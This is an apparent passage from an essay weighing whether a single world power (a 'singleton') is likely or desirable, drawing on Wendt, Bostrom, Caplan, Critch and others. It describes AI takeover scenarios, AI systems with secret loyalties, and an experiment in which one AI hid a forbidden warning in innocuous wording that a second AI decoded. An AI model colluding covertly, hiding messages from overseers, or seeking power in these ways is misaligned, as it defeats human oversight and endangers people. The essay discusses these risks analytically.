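Wendt bases his prediction on a theory as well as the trend. He guesses that a world state will form within 100 to 200 years, though he says his theory doesn't depend on the date. He defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. A world state would need three things that don't exist today: members that no longer see one another as military threats, a commitment to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and a binding procedure for deciding when to use force.

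Countries in Wendt's world state could keep their own armies, cultures and economic policies, and there might be no world president. Wendt says a completed European Union on a global scale would qualify. It would probably also be a singleton if its common institutions could stop any member from breaking away and settle disputes over territory and other major questions. But Bostrom's definition of a singleton doesn't require legitimacy, so a dictatorship that ruled the world by terror could be a singleton without being a world state in Wendt's sense.

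Part of his argument is that states that can't rely on anyone else for protection compete to develop better weapons, so wars become more destructive, until even a strong state can't protect its people. Thomas Hobbes thought that individuals accept a government because anyone could kill them in their sleep. States used to be much harder to destroy, but nuclear missiles have made them vulnerable too.

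Wendt accepts that this isn't enough. Nuclear deterrence may keep the peace, and states may prefer that standoff to giving up their independence. Even if everyone would be safer under a common authority, no state wants to be the first to disarm.

Wendt therefore adds a desire for recognition. People and groups want others to accept them as having rights of their own, and will sometimes risk their lives for this. A master can force a slave to show respect, but he places little value on respect from someone whose opinion he despises, and the slave will keep trying to escape. Wendt concludes that unequal relationships are unstable and that only mutual recognition can last. As states recognise one another as equals, their people come to feel part of a larger group, which makes a common authority easier to accept.

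Wendt describes a series of stages in which states start out as enemies with no rights, then accept one another's right to exist, stop settling disputes by war and agree to defend one another against aggressors. Each arrangement leaves some people unprotected, and Wendt thinks the process can stop only when a world state guarantees everyone's rights. In his 2015 talk, he added that even a world of peaceful democracies would contain a central contradiction, because democracies hold that those who hold power should be accountable to the people it affects, yet each would keep the right to kill foreigners without being accountable to them.

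### Why it might not be inevitable

Wendt compares the international system to an embryo, which grows into an adult unless something interrupts it. But biologists know how embryos develop from watching many of them, whereas nobody has watched a system of states become a world state. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt's theory leaves too little room for human choice. As a constructivist, Wendt holds that states' identities and interests come from how they treat one another. If people made the current system, they can presumably keep it or change it into something else.

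Wendt allows for choice about the route to a world state and for long setbacks. He claims that every arrangement short of a world state is unstable. But an unstable system could also cycle, with alliances forming, growing into unions and breaking up again. A world state might be unstable too, if some group decided it could win more recognition by leaving. And a system of states could last a very long time if nuclear deterrence kept working.

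His argument also relies on human psychology. Forced respect may not satisfy people, but a powerful AI might not care about respect at all. If AIs made most of the important decisions, the pressure from weapons might remain while the desire for recognition disappeared.

### A union that falls short of a singleton

Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that three major schools of thought in international relations all give reasons to expect some form of global unity. They define a world system of governance as a set of institutions that greatly reduces the risk of war between states, settles disputes with an authority people accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier.

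Among constructivists, they cite Wendt. Among realists, who emphasise power and security, they cite writers who thought that nuclear weapons would force states to unite or be destroyed. From liberals, they cite arguments that trade makes war more expensive, that international institutions tend to grow because they are useful, and that democracies rarely fight one another. They note that world trade rose from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022. They also suggest that if a world system emerges, it will probably do so within a few centuries.

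Trade between the European powers was also growing before 1914, but it didn't prevent the First World War. Each school has members who reject the prediction. The realist John Mearsheimer argues that states won't hand power to institutions their rivals might control, and that oceans make it too hard for one state to conquer all the others. Jebari and Adler reply that aircraft, satellites and cyberweapons have made oceans a weaker barrier than they were for the British Empire.

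Even if they are right, the result may not be a singleton. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes a similar division among scholars, some of whom imagine a formal world state while others prefer something much looser. The liberal version could end as a union of states so closely tied that none wanted to fight, but with no central body able to stop a state that later decided to.

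Deudney proposes something in between. Several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use nuclear weapons, rather than one government controlling them all. Such a system might be able to prevent every attempt to seize power but unable to decide anything else, in which case it would have only one of the two powers in Bostrom's definition. Deudney thinks it could be stable as long as Earth is the only independent power, but colonies on Mars would bring back the original problem.

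### Coordination without a government

Assadi considers this as part of a wider question about whether humanity will choose its future or be pushed by competition into one that almost nobody wanted, as may have happened when farming replaced hunting and gathering. Farmers were often less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but the land could feed more of them, so they won the fights over it. A world government could prevent this kind of outcome, but he thinks strong cooperation between independent powers, or very strong defences, might too.

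One of his examples of cooperation is the fishers of Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a fair turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. On a larger scale, governments cooperated to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

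Cooperation could become a singleton if it went far enough. Bostrom gives the example of a self-enforcing moral code, which has no ruler. To be a singleton, the code would have to stop any group from overturning it and guide major decisions worldwide, and the ozone agreement did neither. It can also be hard to tell cooperation from government. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when its first constitution gave the central government very little power.

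A world government could also come from an unexpected source. In AD 600, someone trying to predict who would unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Byzantine and Persian empires. Within about a century and a half, Islamic rulers controlled most of the region. Assadi suggests that a new religion or ideology could similarly surprise us.

### Technologies that help and hinder

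Surveillance makes it easier to form and keep a singleton. Governments are more likely to sign a treaty banning a weapon if they can check that others are obeying it, and a government that could watch everyone would find rebels more easily. Ways of making binding commitments would also help. Assadi describes a proposal for states to deposit a large sum of money that they would lose if they broke an agreement.

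Surveillance and deposits work better together, because a state that is more likely to be caught breaking a treaty can be deterred by a smaller deposit. Suppose that a state could gain 10 by secretly breaking a treaty, but would lose its deposit if caught. If inspectors would catch it 60 per cent of the time, the deposit must be more than 16.7. If surveillance raises the chance to 95 per cent, just over 10.5 is enough. But someone has to hold the deposit, and a great power might take it back by force. Future cryptography might allow a computer network to hold it instead, at least if the deposit is digital.

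Cryptography can also work against unity. It lets people communicate and plan without any government listening, and it could help a state conceal a weapons programme or an AI project. But some cryptographic methods let one side prove a fact without revealing anything else. Assadi imagines the United States using something like this to prove it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, without revealing where its weapons were.

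A more ambitious idea is for rivals to jointly build a robot that would enforce their treaty. Each would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden anything in the robot's program. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software for checking whether an object was a real nuclear weapon, but hide a flaw in it. The winning program looked harmless but could wrongly identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon. A state could have used it to get credit for destroying fakes while keeping its real weapons.

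Assadi isn't convinced that AIs could make commitments more easily by showing one another their code, partly because technology may help deceivers as much as inspectors. He also considers whether wealth could make cooperation easier, since most people care less about each extra dollar as they get richer and so have less to gain from fighting. This wouldn't apply to an AI that values each extra unit of resources as much as the last.

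Cheap defence makes conquest harder. If every small country could shoot down missiles and repel invaders at little expense, even a power with most of the world's wealth might be unable to conquer them all. Cheap defence also weakens the case for a voluntary union, since countries that can protect themselves have less need of a common protector. Cheap weapons of mass destruction can deter a conqueror, but they also make it more dangerous to leave everyone independent, which is why some writers expect them to lead to a world state.

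### What do the forecasts mean?

Few writers have put a number on the chance of a singleton, and those who give a number or a verbal forecast are often talking about different things:

| Source | What would happen | Conditions or date | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Earth-originating life forms a singleton | Eventually | More likely than not |
| Wendt | A world state forms | Perhaps 100 to 200 years | Inevitable |
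| Jebari and Adler | A world system of governance forms, possibly only a union of states | If humanity survives; probably within a few centuries | Likely |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | One AGI disables all the others | If at least one AGI seeks power | At least 92 per cent in one example, 0.3 per cent in another |
| Hanson | His model of uncoordinated settlers describes at least 5 per cent of our descendants well | In a million years | At least 5 per cent |

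Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's figures are illustrative and apply only if an AGI that seeks power exists. If the chance of such an AGI ever existing were 30 per cent, their 92 per cent figure would give about a 28 per cent chance of a singleton by this route. The chance of unity by agreement would add to that. Hanson's forecast is compatible with Bostrom's, because a singleton could form and later lose control of its settlers.

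Assadi gives a formula, but no numbers, for the minimum chance that competition decides humanity's future. The formula multiplies three chances: that there is no world government, that there is no strong cooperation if there is no world government, and that there is no strong defence if both are missing. If these chances were 60, 70 and 50 per cent, for example, the minimum would be 21 per cent. The other 79 per cent would include worlds in which many independent powers live safely behind strong defences, so it would not be the chance of a singleton.

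The likelihood also depends on how long the singleton must last. Bostrom's hypothesis would be true even if a singleton existed for only a century. Assadi, who wants to know what shapes most of the future, notes that even a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life.

Even if a singleton is unlikely to form in any one decade, it can be very likely to form eventually, but only if it remains possible for long enough. Suppose that every decade there is a 1 per cent chance that a singleton forms, and a 2 per cent chance that one becomes permanently impossible because humanity dies out or independent settlements spread beyond anyone's control. The chance that a singleton ever forms is then about 1/(1 + 2), or one in three. If governments delayed independent settlement and so reduced the chance of losing the opportunity to 1 per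 cent per decade, the chance that a singleton ever forms would rise to about one in two, even though its chance of forming in any given decade would be no higher while it remained possible.

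## Would a singleton be better than a world of many powers?

Even if a singleton is likely to form, it could be a disaster. Bostrom says singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He argues only that a good one could solve four problems that independent powers might never solve.

Arms races waste resources even without a war, and could end in extinction if they produce powerful enough weapons. A race to colonise space might use up much of the resources the settlers are competing for, as in Hanson's model. Extreme inequality is another danger, because one state, elite or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and take enormous resources from everyone else. The winner might then become a singleton, so Bostrom suggests that people could share the benefits more fairly by creating one beforehand. The last problem he raises is that evolution could gradually remove what people value.

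Not every singleton would want to solve them all. A world dictatorship would end arms races but could make inequality much worse.

### What competition might remove

Bostrom developed his worry about evolution in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Evolution has produced minds that enjoy music, friendship and jokes, but he sees no firm reason to expect it to keep them. Digital minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs. If the most efficient programs weren't conscious, the economy could keep growing with nobody left to experience anything.

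In his other scenario, minds with hobbies lose out to minds that only work. People may have evolved to dance and tell jokes partly because doing so shows others how healthy and clever they are. If an auditor could inspect a digital mind directly, such displays would lose that purpose.

Suppose people who make time for art and friendship own 99 per cent of all wealth, and minds that only work own the rest. The first group's wealth grows by 2 per cent a year and the second group's by 3 per cent. The two groups are equally rich after about 470 years, and after 1,000 years the first group owns about 0.6 per cent of all wealth. A singleton could prevent this with a yearly tax of about 1 per cent on the second group's wealth.

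But on these figures the first group also becomes 400 million times as rich as it was. It is worse off only if the workers can take its property, or if what matters is the share of all resources that goes to worthwhile lives. Patient people could also work as hard as their rivals and enjoy themselves later, like the civilisation that delays good lives until the race for galaxies is over. This plan is harder if consciousness is a handicap, because unconscious workers would have to bring conscious minds back at the end.

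### Inventions that only strong governance could contain

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) gives another reason to want stronger global institutions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it has been drawn.

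A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to ban nuclear physics, but other scientists would rediscover the method. Even if governments banned glass, pieces of it would remain everywhere.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing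 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, the rest would still destroy 80 cities, so prevention would have to be extremely reliable.

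He suggests this might require everyone to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behaviour and officers review the results. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Every state would have to take part, since a country that refused could become a base for attackers.

Better policing wouldn't help if the danger came from governments. Suppose a new weapon let whoever struck first destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. Even governments that preferred peace would have a strong reason to attack, and only an authority that could disarm and inspect all of them could reliably remove that reason. But that authority might be much weaker than a singleton, because it could leave most taxes and laws to its members.

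Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on whether the world should build these institutions. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Waiting for clear evidence would be risky, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. But a dictator could also use a system kept ready for emergencies. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use and giving each official only the information they need. He leaves open how well these safeguards would work.

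### A tyranny without neighbours

When a state goes bad today, other countries help limit the damage. Rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and its reformers can point to better-run countries. About 3 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. As Bostrom points out, none of these protections would work against a bad singleton, because there would be nothing outside it.

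The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes the same point about people who "vote with their feet" and adds that world government would worsen the problem of ill-informed voters.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that rival states, besides offering refuge, can make a totalitarian regime less likely to last. In an extract from a draft chapter, published by Econlib (2005), he asks whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by luck. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax its controls after Mao, so to last, a regime must find successors who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see abroad may weaken their faith. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma.

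In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. In the finished chapter, he put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. These are guesses, but they show how much of the danger he attributes to unification. He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could persuade people to accept a world government that turns out to be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent.

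The legal scholar Ilya Somin shares this concern in a post for The Volokh Conspiracy. But he thinks that even if a world government formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be far below 50 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also describes serious obstacles to such a regime, which would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

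According to *Stable totalitarianism*, war, resistance and failed successions have usually brought totalitarian states down. A world government would have no foreign enemies to fight, and AI might remove the other two threats, since loyal machines could suppress rebels and wouldn't die of old age. Caplan's historical argument may therefore understate how long a future tyranny could last.

Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies within it. A world republic might let its provinces try different laws and guarantee everyone the right to move between them. People could still leave bad governments and copy good ones. But this would protect them mainly from bad provincial governments. A central government that turned bad could close the borders, so the provinces would need some power that the centre couldn't take away.

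### Values that are only slightly wrong

In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says a singleton might be useful if it kept humanity from destroying itself, though it could reduce people's autonomy. He adds that if its values were even subtly bad, most of the future's value might be lost.

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought, explains how this could happen. The value of the future may depend on many factors that multiply together, such as how many people live, how well they live, and whether society recognises which minds can suffer. If there are ten such factors and a civilisation achieves 80 per cent of the ideal on each, it achieves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the best possible result, compared with 80 per cent if the factors added up.

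Sandberg also suspects that some kinds of value may not exist yet. Pleasure and pain probably appeared long before anyone had a sense of justice, and future minds might discover something more important than any of these. He compares people today to primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the greatest good.

A singleton could keep its goals open to revision, though it would then be less predictable and might drift towards something worse. Having many powers helps only if some of them avoid the mistake. If every power ignored the suffering of digital minds, for example, dividing the world among them wouldn't protect those minds.

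### Ruin without a culprit

A world of many powers can fail in its own ways. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes one in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his scenario, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. Automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, and eventually they can make almost anything without human workers.

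At first people receive many cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

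Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third the banks automate too. They all end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop a single member. Similarly, closing one reckless company would leave its competitors under the same pressure. He therefore wants both AI systems that care about people and rules that reduce the pressure.

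Critch's story is less convincing if each company's AI really serves its shareholders, because the company could automate as fast as its rivals and still spend its profits on clean water. The story needs some further failure, such as boards that stop checking their AI's decisions because checking slows them down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) adds that states and companies serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes. If AI supplies both, ordinary people may lose influence even if nobody sets out to exclude them.

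AI agents can also come into conflict even when each serves its own users faithfully, because the users want different things, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes.

### Is one superintelligence more dangerous than several?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. Humanity then has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler if one defeats all the others, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People might also influence events by joining coalitions, as small states do.

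This argument depends on how many allies humanity needs. Suppose there are 100 equally strong superintelligences, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If humanity needs five allies to survive, its chance is about 98 per cent. If it needs 20, the chance is about 0.2 per cent, below the 10 per cent chance with a single ruler.

The chances may not be independent either. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, nearly all the superintelligences could be hostile, and having more of them would hardly help.

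Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that endless war between superintelligences could kill people who were on neither side. If such wars were likely enough, a single gamble on one ruler might be safer. Many superintelligences therefore look better than a singleton if defence is easy and a few allies can protect humanity, but worse if any one of them could destroy everything.

### Cooperation without a ruler

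Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence. It combines the knowledge of many people and institutions, and voluntary trade gives each of them something they want. People could bring new AIs into this system and let them keep one another in check, instead of building one AI to rule in everyone's interest.

Its model is the US Constitution, which divides power between institutions that have reasons to oppose one another. This slows government but makes tyranny less likely. The framers didn't need to agree on an ideal society or find perfectly good rulers.

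Foresight Institute also warns that attempts to create a singleton could start a war. If a government believes that a rival's AI will soon be able to take over the world, it has a reason to attack first. The danger of war exists even if such an AI is impossible, as long as governments believe in it. This argument is much weaker against a singleton that the main powers create together than against one that a single side tries to impose. Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton by force is dangerous, but adds that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

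Voluntary cooperation has limits. Two countries can make a deal that benefits both while endangering a third, and people with nothing left to trade may get nothing. AIs might also cooperate with one another against the people they are supposed to protect. Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which one AI knew bad news about Microsoft that it wasn't allowed to reveal. It hid a warning in a remark about clouds on the horizon, and a second AI understood the warning and used it to give investment advice.

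### Who would hold the power?

The number of top-level powers is a poor guide to how many people have a say. A singleton can share power among billions of people, while five separate powers could all be dictatorships.

AI could reduce that number of people sharply. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. A leader with AI workers and robot soldiers might not need them. AI systems could also have secret loyalties to whoever built them, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself. The proposed remedies include inspecting AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the best ones. These would help prevent a dictatorship in a united or a divided world.

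In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why a wide spread of power could make the future better even if most people have the wrong values. Suppose 90 per cent of power belongs to people who care only about the Milky Way, and 10 per cent to people who want flourishing lives throughout the reachable universe. The majority can keep the Milky Way and let the minority settle nearly all the other galaxies. Both groups then get almost everything they want. If one person chosen at random from the same population ruled alone, there would be only a 10 per cent chance that the ruler would try to fill the other galaxies with flourishing lives.

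Compromise works less well if both sides want as much as possible of the same resources, for example if one wants to make paperclips and the other staples. Threats could also ruin a compromise. A singleton might be better than independent powers at preventing them, and it could enforce the original bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument therefore supports sharing power widely, either among many powers or within a singleton that its members created by treaty.

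### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes concern facts, such as whether black-ball technologies exist, whether safeguards can restrain a world government, and whether AI makes attack easier than defence. But people who agreed on all the facts might still disagree about whether a singleton would be better. Suppose they accept these made-up probabilities:

| Outcome | Many powers | Singleton |
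|---|---|---|
| Good future | 65% | 75% |
| Extinction | 30% | 5% |
| Lasting tyranny | 5% | 20% |

Let a good future be worth 100 and extinction 0. Someone who also values lasting tyranny at 0 prefers the singleton, because its expected value is 75 and that of many powers is 65. Someone who values tyranny at −100 prefers many powers, because the expected values are then 55 for the singleton and 60 for many powers. Caplan suggested in his chapter that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

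People can also disagree about how good the good future would be. Someone who values national self-government for its own sake might score a good singleton at only 80. Even if they thought tyranny no worse than extinction, they would value the singleton at 60 overall and prefer many powers.

New evidence can still change the answer. If better safeguards halved the singleton's chance of tyranny to 10 per cent and raised its chance of a good future to 85 per cent, even the person who valued tyranny at −100 would prefer the singleton, by 75 to 60.

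Independent powers can also unite later, but Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever. This is a reason to wait until people know more about how to design a safe singleton. But waiting is also dangerous, because a black ball might appear first, or settlers might spread too far for anyone to unite them.
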